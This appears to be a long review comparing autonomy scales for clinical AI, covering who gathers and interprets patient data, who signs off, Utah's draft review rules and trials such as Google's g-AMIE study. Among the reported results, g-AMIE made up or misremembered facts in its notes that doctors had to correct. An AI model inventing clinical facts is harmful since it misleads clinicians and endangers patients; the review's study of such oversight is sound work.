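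| 1 | Data presentation | AI suggests | Clinician assistance | Tool | A1: advisory decision support |
| 2 | Clinical decision-support | AI decides under constant oversight | Partial automation, reactive support | Consultant | A2: human-confirmed execution |
| 3 | Conditional automation | AI decides with human backup | Conditional automation, contextual proactivity | Collaborator | A3: bounded delegated action |
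| 4 | High automation | AI decides without backup | High automation, proactive decision support | Expert | A4: adaptive autonomous management |
| 5 | Full automation | No such level | Full automation, autonomous operation | Agent | No such level |
| What moves a system up | Responsibility for monitoring, backup, breadth of domain | Power to act, less human supervision | Initiative and control | A larger role for the AI, linked to capability | Authority to execute |

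Some differences are only in numbering. Liu and Liu's A0 and A1 correspond roughly to Levels 1 and 2 of the 2020 scale, so subtracting one from the 2020 level gives theirs. This doesn't work for higher levels, because the 2020 scale has no separate level for software that prepares an order and waits for approval, and Liu and Liu don't divide delegated action by whether a backup clinician is available.

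### Shorter scales and scales that set limits

Having fewer levels doesn't remove the ambiguity. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) draws on driving, surgical robotics and general AI agents to define three levels for medical agents: assisted autonomy, cooperative autonomy and fully autonomous operation.

An agent at the assisted level responds to explicit requests, and a clinician confirms every decision. At the cooperative level, it breaks a task into parts and chooses its own tools, but a clinician still reviews the output before anyone acts on it. These two levels differ mainly in the agent's initiative and skill, since a clinician has the final say at both. The fully autonomous agent has more authority and runs a whole workflow, from checking image quality to scheduling follow-up, with little oversight. It still passes exceptional cases to a human, so it would count as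 conditional automation on several of the longer ladders.

*The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classifies 8,532 registered studies by how far the AI is integrated into care. At Level 1, the AI runs silently and sends no clinical output to the care team. At Level 2, a clinician receives the output and keeps authority over what to do. Level 4 covers closed-loop or adaptive operation. Even an extremely capable model would be at Level 1 if researchers were only recording its predictions to see whether they came true. The paper also divides Level 2 into A1 and A2, depending on whether the trial protocol requires human review. These labels are unrelated to Liu and Liu's A1 and A2.

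Other scales set out what a system should be allowed to do. In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026), each level requires evidence. A system starts by flagging discrepancies and may recommend actions once it has proved reliable. It may act within narrow limits, under continued supervision, once there is convincing evidence that it behaves safely and stably. J3016 levels, by contrast, describe a system's design, so an untested prototype can be at Level 4. A hospital manager who reads "Level 3" on a product sheet would need to know whether the number reflects the product's performance or only its design.

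*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* has a four-tier scale that sorts tasks. A hospital assigns each task a tier based on its clinical risk, how easily someone can verify the output, how urgent it is and how much it depends on a physician's judgement. Tier 0 is for work that physicians must lead, such as high-stakes decisions that are hard to check or could cause irreversible harm. On most of the other ladders, zero instead describes how little the AI does. Drafting documents is at Tier 1.

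Two days after their gradient appeared, Liu and Liu (2026) published a separate ladder for AI that acts on the patient's body. *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* argues that a machine must be competent, but that its permitted authority should also depend on how recoverable its failures are. A failure is recoverable if someone could detect it, interrupt it and reverse or compensate for the harm, and if its consequences are limited. Two equally skilled machines could therefore receive different permissions because one does damage that is harder to undo. In the paper's example, if a system that repositions patients fails the recovery criteria, the hospital has to restrict its use, have it redesigned or refuse to authorise it.

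### Why equal numbers need not mean equal autonomy

Festor and colleagues rank mainly by authority, as do Liu and Liu, although the two groups measure it differently. Morris and colleagues link their roles to capability, and Kim and colleagues combine initiative with control. The same split exists outside medicine. *Defining AI Agents* identifies three ways to measure an agent's autonomy: by its performance on tasks, its role towards the user or the user's role towards it.

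*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* takes the last approach. Its five levels describe the user as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy independently of its capability, since even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. The term "consultant" can mislead because Morris uses it for an AI that waits for someone to call on it. In the user-based scale, the consultant is the human, and the agent takes the initiative in planning and doing the work.

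The ladders can rank the same two systems in different orders, so a table converting one ladder's levels to another's would not be enough. For example, they may differ on whether a pump that adjusts a drug towards a doctor's target under a nurse's supervision is more autonomous than an agent that studies a patient's record unprompted, suggests a diagnosis and drafts a treatment plan for a doctor to approve.

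Under Festor and colleagues' definitions, the pump is at Level 2 and the agent at Level 1, because only the pump acts on the patient. Kim and colleagues' definitions probably reverse the order, with the pump at Level 2 because it carries out a commanded task and the agent at Level 3 because it takes initiative. On Liu and Liu's gradient, the agent is at A2 if its plan includes orders that are ready to send. The pump is at A3 if each dose change counts as a separate action, but arguably at A2 if the doctor's original instruction authorises all the changes. A conversion table cannot reconcile scales that rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

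*Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots working alongside clinicians, recommends describing autonomy along four linked dimensions instead. They are what the robot can sense, plan or do; what the AI can recommend, prioritise or explain; how far the work can proceed without continuous human input; and who sets goals, approves risky actions, can override the system and remains accountable. This would show clearly how the pump and the agent differ, but it would be harder to use in a rule such as "no system above Level 2 may run at night", because whoever wrote the rule would have to decide which of the four dimensions matters.

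## Gathering and interpreting patient information

Most of the autonomy scales describe what a system does with information about a patient. They give much less detail on how the system gets that information, although questions, old records and tests take up a large part of an ordinary consultation.

A scale for medical language models covers this early work most fully. In *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025) surveyed how researchers test such models and sorted the models' uses into four levels. At L0, the model explains medical topics without advising anyone in particular, for example by answering "What is MRI?" At L1, it extracts facts from records and combines them, for example by listing the medications in a discharge note. At L2, it makes recommendations for an individual patient, such as whether an MRI scan is appropriate. At L3, an agent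 collects the earlier results, drafts the order for the scan and queues it for a clinician to sign.

The table compares what the ladders for medicine in general assign to the AI in these two functions.

| Ladder | Gathering data | Interpreting data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bitterman and colleagues | Responsibility for monitoring the patient helps set the level; no criterion for history or records | Level 1 presents data, Level 2 supports the clinician's judgement, Levels 3 to 5 make the judgement |
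| Festor and colleagues | No criterion | Level 1 gives an output that the clinician may ignore; Level 3 must recognise its own doubtful outputs |
| Kim and colleagues | Level 2 retrieves history on request; Level 3 recommends tests | Level 1 gives simple alerts, Level 2 summarises results on request, Level 3 suggests diagnoses and flags omissions |
| Ye and colleagues | L1 extracts and combines recorded data; L3 uses tools to collect it | L0 explains in general terms; L2 reasons about the individual patient |
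| Morris's scale in Safavi-Naini and colleagues | No criterion | No separate criterion; Level 1 gives recommendations |
| Liu and Liu | No separate criterion | A0 informs, A1 recommends |
| *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* | Level 3 checks the quality of images as the scanner produces them | Level 1 proposes findings on request, Level 2 combines results from several tools, Level 3 diagnoses |

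### From showing data to making sense of it

The lowest levels differ in whether the software needs information about the patient. At Level 1 of the 2020 proposal, "Data presentation", the software shows a clinician the patient's own data. At Ye and colleagues' L0, a model can explain what an MRI scan is without any information about the person asking. However, they also place simplifying lab reports at L0, and that usually requires a patient's report.

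Kim and colleagues' Level 1 includes basic charts and alerts that follow fixed rules, such as a warning that a lab value is out of range. Such an alert already involves a little interpretation, because someone had to decide what range counts as normal. Kim and colleagues still write that AI at this level performs no part of the "dynamic clinical task", and they leave the clinician responsible for interpreting what it shows. SAE excludes lane-departure warnings from its levels for a similar reason.

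*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* puts software that detects and annotates features on an X-ray at L1, because it makes no independent clinical judgement, and software that analyses the findings and recommends a diagnosis or treatment plan at L2. This distinction would settle how to classify a program that outlines a suspicious patch on a mammogram, which could be at either Level 1 or Level 2 of the 2020 proposal. But detection is hard to separate from judgement, because calling a patch suspicious is already a judgement that it may not be normal tissue.

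Higher on the scale, the software starts to select and condense information. At Kim and colleagues' Level 2, it retrieves specific parts of the patient's history, summarises recent lab results or outlines a structure in an image, but only when a clinician asks or a predefined trigger fires. The clinician actively monitors this work and has to intervene if the output is wrong. Ye and colleagues put the same kind of summary at L1, below the levels that involve reasoning about what the patient needs. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* also places image outlining and draft reports at Level 1, although that is the lowest of its three levels.

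Kim and colleagues' Level 3 begins when the software offers suggestions without being asked. Besides suggesting diagnoses, it may flag a possible omission in a standard care plan or recommend the next tests. For Ye and colleagues, the corresponding step, from L1 to L2, depends on whether the model reasons about an individual patient, not on who started the exchange.

If a doctor asks a program to list the possible causes of a patient's burning pain, Ye and colleagues would place this at L2. Its level on Kim and colleagues' scale is less clear. They give suggesting diagnoses as an example of Level 3, but their benchmark counts explaining a possible diagnosis from the given evidence as a reactive task, and they call Level 2 reactive support.

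At the highest levels of these scales, gathering and interpreting patient information are no longer separate from acting on it. Kim and colleagues' Level 4 system adjusts a drug's dose from real-time patient data, or sorts patients by urgency, for long periods without oversight, so nobody reviews the interpretation before the system acts on it.

### Monitoring, records, tests and history

Of these scales, only Bitterman and colleagues' uses responsibility for monitoring the patient to help set the level. Kim and colleagues and Ye and colleagues include reading the patient's record in their level definitions. Both of their scales are for language models, for which records are an obvious source of text.

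Ordering a test is harder to place because it is both a way of gathering data and an action. On Liu and Liu's gradient, a program that recommends a urine culture would be at A1, and one that sends the order to the laboratory without a doctor's approval would be at A3, alongside programs that prescribe within set limits. A3 seems right for a program that orders CT scans, which expose the patient to radiation, but high for one that only asks the laboratory to look at a urine sample again.

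The largest gap in the table's level definitions is history-taking. None of them mentions questioning a patient, which is how most consultations begin. Kim and colleagues place MediQ, a system that asks questions, at or near Level 3, but their examples for that level are suggestions and flags. Ye and colleagues count benchmarks of conversations with patients or clinicians as relevant to L0, L1 and L2, so it is unclear which level a history-taking program belongs to.

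Festor and colleagues' levels begin at the point where an AI system produces an output that a human can see. A program that recommends a dose of blood-pressure medication is at Level 1 whether it reads the patient's measurements from a monitor, searches the notes for them or needs a nurse to type them in. In discussing safety, Festor and colleagues note that a program learning to play an Atari game has access to all the relevant information about the game, whereas a program treating sepsis has only partial information about the patient, which leaves the patient's state uncertain. They treat this as a difficulty in training the program and collecting safety evidence, and it does not affect the level.

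The safeguard at Level 3 is the program's ability to identify its own doubtful outputs, and it is weaker when relevant information about the patient was never collected. A program can detect that two blood-pressure readings conflict, but it is much less likely to detect that the patient takes a herbal remedy nobody has asked about.

### What the doctor never sees

A report from the National Academy of Medicine describes diagnosis as "essentially a data curation and analysis activity", in which clinicians gather and combine enough information to work out what is wrong with a patient. If so, whoever gathers the information does part of the diagnosis, even when someone else signs off on it.

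In the bladder-infection example, suppose a program on a tablet takes the history before the doctor comes in. It asks about pain, fever, back pain and earlier infections, but not about pregnancy. The doctor reads the history, agrees that it describes a simple infection and signs a prescription for a drug that is unsuitable in early pregnancy. Every step she could see was sound. A careful doctor would have asked about pregnancy herself, but a history that looks complete gives her less reason to.

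A program that gathers patient information can shape a decision just through what it selects for the doctor to read. The risk of omissions is still a poor argument against letting software gather data, because people also leave things out of histories, and a program with a good list of questions may omit less than a tired doctor does.

According to the National Academy of Medicine, doctors using the diagnostic programs of the 1970s and 1980s, such as MYCIN, had to re-enter a long list of information by hand. This tedious work was one reason the programs fell out of use, but it meant that a clinician had chosen every input. Newer sepsis tools search the record themselves and can add details from admission notes, pharmacy notes and the patient's social history to the blood results. Both kinds of program are at Festor and colleagues' Level 1 if they only advise, although the newer kind also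 selects the evidence.

*Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) recommends choosing the form of automation separately for acquiring data, analysing information, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. The choice should depend on how ready each task is for automation, including whether its setting is regular enough. For example, recording a pulse all day with a heart monitor is a far more regular task than deciding what to ask a frightened patient next.

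### Different levels in intensive care

Intensive care staff divide these functions more clearly than a general practitioner does, and a study of their work used a different level for each task. In *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions*, Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2025) asked how AI would change the jobs of nurses and physicians in six intensive care units. Bienefeld, a work psychologist, observed 30 morning shifts, five in each unit, worked by about 559 staff. She also interviewed the six head physicians, five heads of nursing and one head of nursing education for an hour each.

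The levels themselves came from an earlier study by the same group, in which 19 data science experts and 61 nurses and physicians assessed how far AI should take over each task. The results were:

- **Level 4:** monitoring patient data
- **Level 3:** analysing medical data and documenting clinical information
- **Level 2, partial automation:** diagnosing, and prescribing medication or treatment

The AI's share is therefore largest in gathering data and smallest in the decisions that follow. Interpretation is split between two levels, with analysis at Level 3 and diagnosis at Level 2, but the two can be very close in practice. For example, a program might analyse a patient's data and report a steady fall in urine output and a rise in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally clear. Most intensive care physicians would suspect kidney failure from that report alone.

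Bienefeld and colleagues left Level 1 out of their comparison because AI developers and clinicians considered using AI in direct interactions with patients undesirable, for social and ethical reasons. The respondents were willing to let software do most of the monitoring of a patient's measurements, but did not want it talking to the patient. Many intensive care patients are too ill to say much, so this preference may not hold in general practice, where conversation with the patient supplies most of the data.

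Bienefeld and colleagues then predicted how these levels would affect nurses' and physicians' work. With monitoring at Level 4, nurses could leave the bedside for a while without missing a critical event. With analysis at Level 3, an experienced nurse who suspected that a patient was about to deteriorate could check the hunch before raising it with a physician. The researchers thought diagnosis at Level 2 would stay demanding for physicians, because confirming or rejecting an AI's suggestion takes expert knowledge. Automated analysis worried them more, because it could threaten physicians' autonomy in making decisions and impair their ability to anticipate complications.

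They also warned that experienced staff could lose skills and that younger staff might never acquire them. They compared this to aviation, where pilots who no longer understood what the flight management system was doing reacted wrongly when it surprised them, sometimes with fatal results. A physician who has stopped analysing the data would be in a similar position when asked to judge a diagnosis based on that analysis.

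These warnings are mostly the researchers' own. They asked staff how the units were organised, who was responsible for what and what went wrong, and in the published quotations staff talk more about what they value than what they fear. One head physician said the detective work of diagnosis made the job rewarding and did not want to lose it. The head of nursing education would have welcomed an AI to consult at the bedside, along with the authority to act, when a patient clearly needs a drug that only a physician may order. The study compared existing work with an imagined future, so it provides good evidence about how intensive care staff work now but much weaker evidence about how AI would affect them.

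### A summary that omits a drug allergy

Suppose the woman with the bladder infection once had a severe rash after taking trimethoprim, a common antibiotic for such infections. The only record of the rash is in a hospital letter from six years ago, and nobody added it to her allergy list. Her doctor asks a program to summarise her record. Everything in the summary is accurate, but it omits the rash, and the doctor prescribes trimethoprim.

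The program is at Level 2 on Kim and colleagues' scale because it summarised a record on request. At this level, the clinician has to intervene if the output is wrong. The doctor might notice a false statement in the summary, but she could find an omission only by reading the record that the summary was supposed to save her from reading. The simple alerts at Level 1 would not help either, because a rule that compares prescriptions with the allergy list would find no entry there.

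A Level 3 program might flag the prescription without being asked. Kim and colleagues trained models to do this with examples such as a chart that lists the same drug as a prescription and as an allergy. When a doctor asks whether the medication list is in order, the model should call for an immediate review. That chart contains both facts, but the faulty summary contains only the prescription. A Level 3 program working from the summary would therefore need to go back to the hospital letter and read it correctly.

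Models also seem worse at noticing what is missing from a case than at finding what is there. On Kim and colleagues' benchmark, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered every question about facts stated in a case, but scored only about 82% on detecting significant omissions. DeepSeek-R1 reached 94%. Kim and colleagues' own small model scored 95.1 on omissions, compared with 88.5 after ordinary training. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better. The benchmark's answers are open to some doubt, since three physicians who tried 60 tasks of various kinds chose the official answer only 83.3% of the time.

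Ye and colleagues would place the summary at L1 and treat the missing rash as a failure of completeness. They report that tools for recognising medical concepts often miss negations and misread abbreviations, and that long records with events scattered across many notes leave gaps. The usual scores can hide such a failure. A program that extracted 199 of a record's 200 relevant facts would score 99.5%, but the one it missed could still be the allergy. Ye and colleagues criticise evaluations at this level for concentrating on such scores instead of checking whether the critical fields are complete from end to end.

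The check for unsafe drugs comes one level higher, at L2, where a program compares the patient's medications with her allergies, other conditions and recent lab results. L2 depends on data from L1, so if the L1 program has missed the rash, the L2 program receives a record with no known allergies and does not flag the trimethoprim, even if its own reasoning is faultless. Developers who tested the L2 program only on complete, correct allergy lists would never see this error.

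## Recommendation and final sign-off

Once a doctor has diagnosed a simple bladder infection, software could suggest an antibiotic, or fill in the prescription and leave it for the doctor to release. It could also send the prescription to the pharmacy itself, either while a doctor watches and can stop it, or without any doctor approving that particular prescription. The ladders introduce these steps at different levels, and some omit one or more of them.

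| Ladder | First recommends | First prepares an action for approval | First acts while a clinician watches | First acts without approval of the case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bitterman and colleagues | Level 2 | No separate level | No level | Level 3 |
| Festor and colleagues | Level 1 | No separate level | Level 2 | Level 2, or Level 3 if watching counts as approval |
| Kim and colleagues | Level 3 | No separate level | Level 2, on command | Level 4 |
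| Ye and colleagues | L2 | L3 | No level | No level |
| Morris's scale in Safavi-Naini and colleagues | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| Liu and Liu | A1 | A2 | A3 | A3 |
| *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* | Level 1 | Level 1, as a draft report | No level | Level 3 |

Some of these placements are inferences, because many definitions are only a sentence long. At Level 2 of Morris's scale, a human confirms what the AI does, which suggests that the AI prepares an action first. But Level 3 is defined only as "AI working alongside humans", which could describe almost any division of work.

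Kim and colleagues place recommendation unusually high on their scale. Their software carries out supervised tasks on command at Level 2, before it starts suggesting diagnoses and tests at Level 3. This order makes more sense given that their examples of Level 2 tasks are mild ones, such as summarising lab results. At their Level 3, the clinician still monitors both the AI and the clinical situation.

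Most of the ladders have no separate level for an action that software prepares and a human releases, a step that J3016 lacks too.

### Who decides the dose

Festor and colleagues' example of drug dosing shows how hard it can be to say who made a decision. Suppose a patient with sepsis is given a drug by drip to raise their blood pressure. At Level 1, the doctor need not look at the dose the AI recommends, and the team should be able to manage without the AI. From Level 2 upwards, the AI changes the dose itself, with less human supervision at each level.

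Festor and colleagues also assign the final decision, and responsibility for it, to the human at Levels 0 to 2 and to the AI at Levels 3 and 4. The AI starts changing doses at Level 2, but the final decision passes to it only at Level 3, when doctors stop watching continuously. At Level 2, the AI may already have raised the dose before anyone has considered that change, yet the human still counts as having made the decision because an expert can take over at any time.

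Watching can reasonably count as deciding when the drug is given by drip, since a doctor who sees the blood pressure climb too far can turn the dose down within minutes. This is less convincing for a single injection, because the drug is already in the patient by the time the doctor objects. How far watching counts as deciding depends on how quickly the action takes effect and whether anyone can reverse it.

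Bitterman and colleagues also move the decision from the clinician to the system between Levels 2 and 3, but the levels themselves differ. Their Level 2 software supports a judgement, while Festor and colleagues' Level 2 software can already change the dose.

Festor and colleagues' Level 2 also covers cases where a person administers the doses the AI recommends, provided an expert continuously reviews its output. For example, a nurse might set the pump to whatever number appears on the screen. On Liu and Liu's gradient, software that only displays a number would be at A1, even if the nurse always follows it.

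### An order that is ready to send

Liu and Liu draw the line between A1 and A2 where advice becomes an order that a computer can carry out. In the bladder-infection case, an A1 program might recommend five days of nitrofurantoin, a common antibiotic for such infections. The doctor then enters the drug, dose and duration in the prescribing form. At A2, the program fills in the form and the doctor presses a button to release it.

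The recommendation may be identical at A1 and A2, and at both levels nothing reaches the pharmacy unless the doctor acts. At A1, following the advice takes some work, about as much as choosing another drug. At A2, accepting takes one click, while changing the drug means editing the form. Entering the dose by hand also gives the doctor a second chance to notice that it is wrong, but it can introduce copying errors that a prepared order avoids.

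At A2, Liu and Liu require the clinician to give explicit, informed and case-specific authorisation before the order goes out. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* makes a similar distinction between tasks. Its Tier 1 covers drafts and summaries that are low-risk, easy to verify and "not directly action enabling". A draft letter to the patient's employer could be in Tier 1, but a completed prescription could not, even if the same program wrote both.

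The boundary between A2 and A3 depends on whether a clinician approves each individual case, so approval given in advance is not enough to keep a program at A2. For example, a hospital committee might agree that women with certain symptoms of infection and no warning signs should get nitrofurantoin, and let a program prescribe it. That program would not be at A2, because no clinician decides whether each woman should get the drug.

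Medicine already has similar arrangements. For example, nurses give vaccines under standing orders, which a doctor signs once for everyone who meets the criteria. At A3, a program likewise checks whether a patient meets the criteria, but a nurse is more likely to notice something the criteria left out.

The same program can be at A2 for some patients and A3 for others. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) objects to keeping AI in a purely supportive role, as current arrangements do, and proposes that it decide some cases alone and support a clinician in the rest. For example, a program might send prescriptions for women with no warning signs and only prepare them for everyone else. Liu and Liu assign a level to a task and action within a workflow, so a hospital could list the two groups of patients as separate workflows, the first at A3 and the second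 at A2.

### Before, during or after the action

People often call all of these arrangements "human in the loop". The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional society for people who work on health information systems, describes that phrase as widely endorsed but poorly defined. In a figure published with its 2026 policy proposals, AMIA distinguishes three positions:

- **In the loop:** a human approves before the AI's output leads to action.
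- **On the loop:** the AI acts independently while a human supervises and intervenes if needed.
- **Out of the loop:** the AI decides and acts without human review.

A2 is in the loop, and Festor and colleagues' Level 2 is on the loop. The figure has no separate position for a doctor who reads through the week's prescriptions on a Friday. No human was reviewing the prescriptions as they went out, so the program was out of the loop, but a hospital with this weekly review is still better off than one where nobody looks.

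AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* divides human involvement into four loops. In the design loop, clinicians and patients help to design the tool. In the clinical loop, clinicians accept, modify or override its output. The governance loop covers who approves a tool for use and on what evidence. In the learning loop, people monitor the tool's performance, audit its accuracy and manage updates. The Friday review takes place after the program has acted, so it belongs to the learning loop. If the program has been ignoring poor kidney function, the review comes too late for the patients it has already treated but can protect later ones.

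The ladders in the table barely cover review after the fact, but a scale for dentistry includes it. In *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, the dentist approves or rejects recommendations at L2. At L3 the dentist starts a task, watches the system carry it out and can interrupt, and the system must stop at a checkpoint before anything irreversible. Oversight takes place at set checkpoints at L4 and after the fact at L5. The scale therefore treats later review as the weakest form of oversight. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, similarly argues that oversight matters most before irreversible or high-consequence actions, and less as a nominal final check.

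AMIA doubts that even requiring a clinician's approval beforehand is enough. Clinicians can catch mistakes in an output only if they understand the system and have the right information, and their years of medical training don't include computational training. AMIA therefore wants them to know at least what data the tool learned from, what it is for and where it fails, and wants the organisation using the tool to keep monitoring it. It still regards tools whose output passes through a clinician as generally lower-risk, and would reserve the strictest regulation for tools that act directly. Its objection to treating the clinician's check as sufficient is a fair criticism of any scale on which sign-off alone keeps a system at a low level.

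### When a signature is a decision

Suppose a doctor finds 60 prepared prescriptions waiting at the end of a clinic and releases them all in three minutes. She has signed off every one, because each is now final and a pharmacist can dispense it. But at three seconds each, she can hardly have decided what all 60 patients should take. Her clicks show that she authorised the prescriptions explicitly, and case by case if she clicked once per patient, but not that she was informed.

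Officials in Utah have tried to write this difference into law. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted a draft on 24 November 2026 and asked for comments, as Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes. Under the draft, a review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the output for that individual before it reaches the patient and has the authority to change or reject it. The draft rules out five kinds of review:

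- spot checks on some of the outputs
- checks made once the patient already has the output
- checks that look only at whether the software ran or the paperwork is finished
- arrangements in which silence from the clinician lets the output go ahead
- reviews by a clinician who has too much to review, or too little time or information, to judge each output

The doctor with 60 prescriptions fails on the last point. A dosing program at Festor and colleagues' Level 2 fails on the fourth point if it changes the dose unless someone intervenes. In that case, the human who makes the final decision, according to Festor and colleagues, would not count as a reviewer in Utah.

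The draft also sorts systems into classes. An assistive system takes no clinical action without a provider's "affirmative decision". A directive system acts under an approved written protocol before a provider reviews the action. The program with the hospital committee's criteria would do this. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. The program behind the 60 prescriptions could be assistive if a click is an affirmative decision, or integrated autonomous if nobody meaningfully reviewed what it prescribed.

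Utah's test is closer to what matters for the patient, but it is harder to apply because the same software could pass on a quiet day and fail on a busy one. J3016 avoids this difficulty by ignoring what people actually do, so a sleeping Level 3 user still counts as ready to take over.

A quick signature isn't always careless. Senior doctors co-sign orders from junior colleagues they trust, and few of them work through each case again. If a program had been right in 10,000 consecutive simple infections, a glance might be enough for the next one. But then the patient's protection comes mainly from the program's record and from whoever keeps checking that the record holds, and the signature adds very little. "A3 with good monitoring" would describe such a program more accurately than A2.

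### An experiment with the same final say

If signing off on a decision meant really making it, physicians with the same final say should perform about equally well with the same AI. Liu and Wu (2026), neither of whom is an author of the A0–A4 gradient, tested something close to this in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians to four groups and analysed 96 of them, 24 per group, after excluding nine who failed attention checks.

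Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination, five easy and five difficult. The physician first gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating, then saw a diagnosis and explanation from GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses matched, the physician went on to the next case. If not, the physician could keep the original diagnosis or change it.

The groups differed only in the information they received about responsibility. The control group got no special instructions. In the full-responsibility group, the physician was solely accountable, and in the equal-responsibility group, accountability was shared equally with the AI's developers. In the dynamic group, cues about accountability appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed.

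The main outcomes were the accuracy of the final diagnosis and the gap between confidence and accuracy, where a smaller gap is better. A physician who was 80% confident on average but right in only six of the ten cases would have a gap of 0.2.

| Group | Final accuracy | Difference from control, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Confidence gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 59.2% | – | 0.150 |
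| Full responsibility | 59.6% | +0.4 (−8.9 to +9.8) | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 (−19.9 to +0.7) | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | +12.5 (+4.3 to +20.7) | 0.040 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no measurable difference to their accuracy. Sharing responsibility equally clearly worsened the confidence gap and may have lowered accuracy, although the interval for accuracy just includes zero. The dynamic group did better than the control group on both measures.

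The groups' first diagnoses were about equally accurate, so the differences arose after the physicians had seen the AI's answer. The equal and dynamic groups also changed their diagnoses at similar rates. The cues therefore seem to have affected which diagnoses physicians changed more than how many they changed. Liu and Wu suggest that physicians who share responsibility may leave more of the thinking to the AI, but did not measure how responsible the physicians in the study felt.

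In all four groups, the AI recommended a diagnosis and the physician made the final one, so all four would be at Level 1 on Festor and colleagues' scale and at A1 on Liu and Liu's. Their accuracy ranged from 49.6% to 71.7%, a difference that a level based only on who makes the final decision would not capture.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The physicians knew which rule applied to them, the cases were exam questions, and each group had only 24 people. Some of the figures are also surprising. With only ten cases, luck alone would normally give even a perfectly calibrated physician a gap of more than 0.04. Simple randomisation followed by exclusions would very rarely leave exactly 24 people in every group, so the allocation may not have been as simple as reported. Liu and Wu recorded their outcomes and analyses before collecting data, but entered the trial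 in a clinical registry (ISRCTN16943519) only afterwards. They also warn that clinicians might start to ignore the cues if they saw them every day.

### Histories by AI, decisions by doctors

The physicians in that trial made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, tested an arrangement in which the doctor comes in after the AI has interviewed the patient by text chat and written up the case. It used guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), a version of AMIE adapted to take a history without giving individual medical advice.

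One part of g-AMIE questions the patient, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to tell them apart. Another part checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains a diagnosis or a recommendation. After the chat, g-AMIE writes a clinical note with an assessment and plan, and drafts a message telling the patient the diagnosis and next steps. A primary care doctor later reads the note beside the full transcript and can edit the note or the message. The doctor then sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

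Vedadi and colleagues call this asynchronous oversight. Approval comes after the conversation but before the patient receives any diagnosis or plan.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care doctor early in independent practice and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. All three were barred from giving advice. Each comparison group had 20 clinicians. Another 20 experienced primary care doctors oversaw the cases without knowing whether the notes came from a person or the AI, and were told to act as if they would be responsible for the outcome. Independent physicians then rated the results.

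| Result | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultations without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Overseeing doctor sent the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overseeing doctor's edits did not improve the diagnoses | 93.3% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
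| Overall quality after oversight rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

Although the acceptance rate was 93.3%, most of the overseeing doctors' signatures were real decisions by any ordinary standard. Across all three groups, the doctors reported a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections. They often added urgent tests or a faster referral, and Vedadi and colleagues found that they consistently corrected facts that g-AMIE had made up or misremembered. In interviews, they described the reviewing as hard work.

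It is harder to show that the overseeing doctors' decisions improved the cases. The independent physicians found no significant improvement in g-AMIE's diagnoses or management plans after editing, and in 21.7% of scenarios they rated the edited diagnoses worse. They rated the overseeing doctor's decision favourably in only half of the g-AMIE cases, mostly objecting to how the doctor had edited the notes. One explanation is that g-AMIE's diagnoses were already good, so there was more room to make them worse than better. Another is that the two groups of physicians wanted different things from a note, since many edits only shortened g-AMIE's long notes. Vedadi and colleagues also suspect that the usual ways of rating notes work less well when an AI writes them.

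The comparison with the other clinicians is less informative about ordinary practice, because doctors rarely take a history while avoiding any hint of a diagnosis and none of the participants had trained for it. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. They also estimate that overseeing g-AMIE took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation, but they took the time for the full consultation from an earlier study.

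g-AMIE needs a doctor's approval for its diagnosis and plan, but it chooses and sends its questions to the patient without a clinician approving any of them. If a message ready to send counts as an executable action, the diagnosis and plan are at A2 on Liu and Liu's gradient. A single level based on who signs off would describe that advice correctly but would not cover g-AMIE's unsupervised conversation with the patient.

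The conversation limits what the doctor can decide. The overseeing doctors could not ask the patient questions themselves, and in interviews they said they wanted more ways to contact patients or escalate care. g-AMIE's questions covered 64.2% of the warning signs listed for each scenario, more than either group of clinicians managed, and even a good clinician would not be expected to ask about all of them. But when an important question was missing from the transcript, the doctor had to either notice the gap and send the patient for another consultation or sign off without the answer.

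## How control returns to the clinician: handover and override

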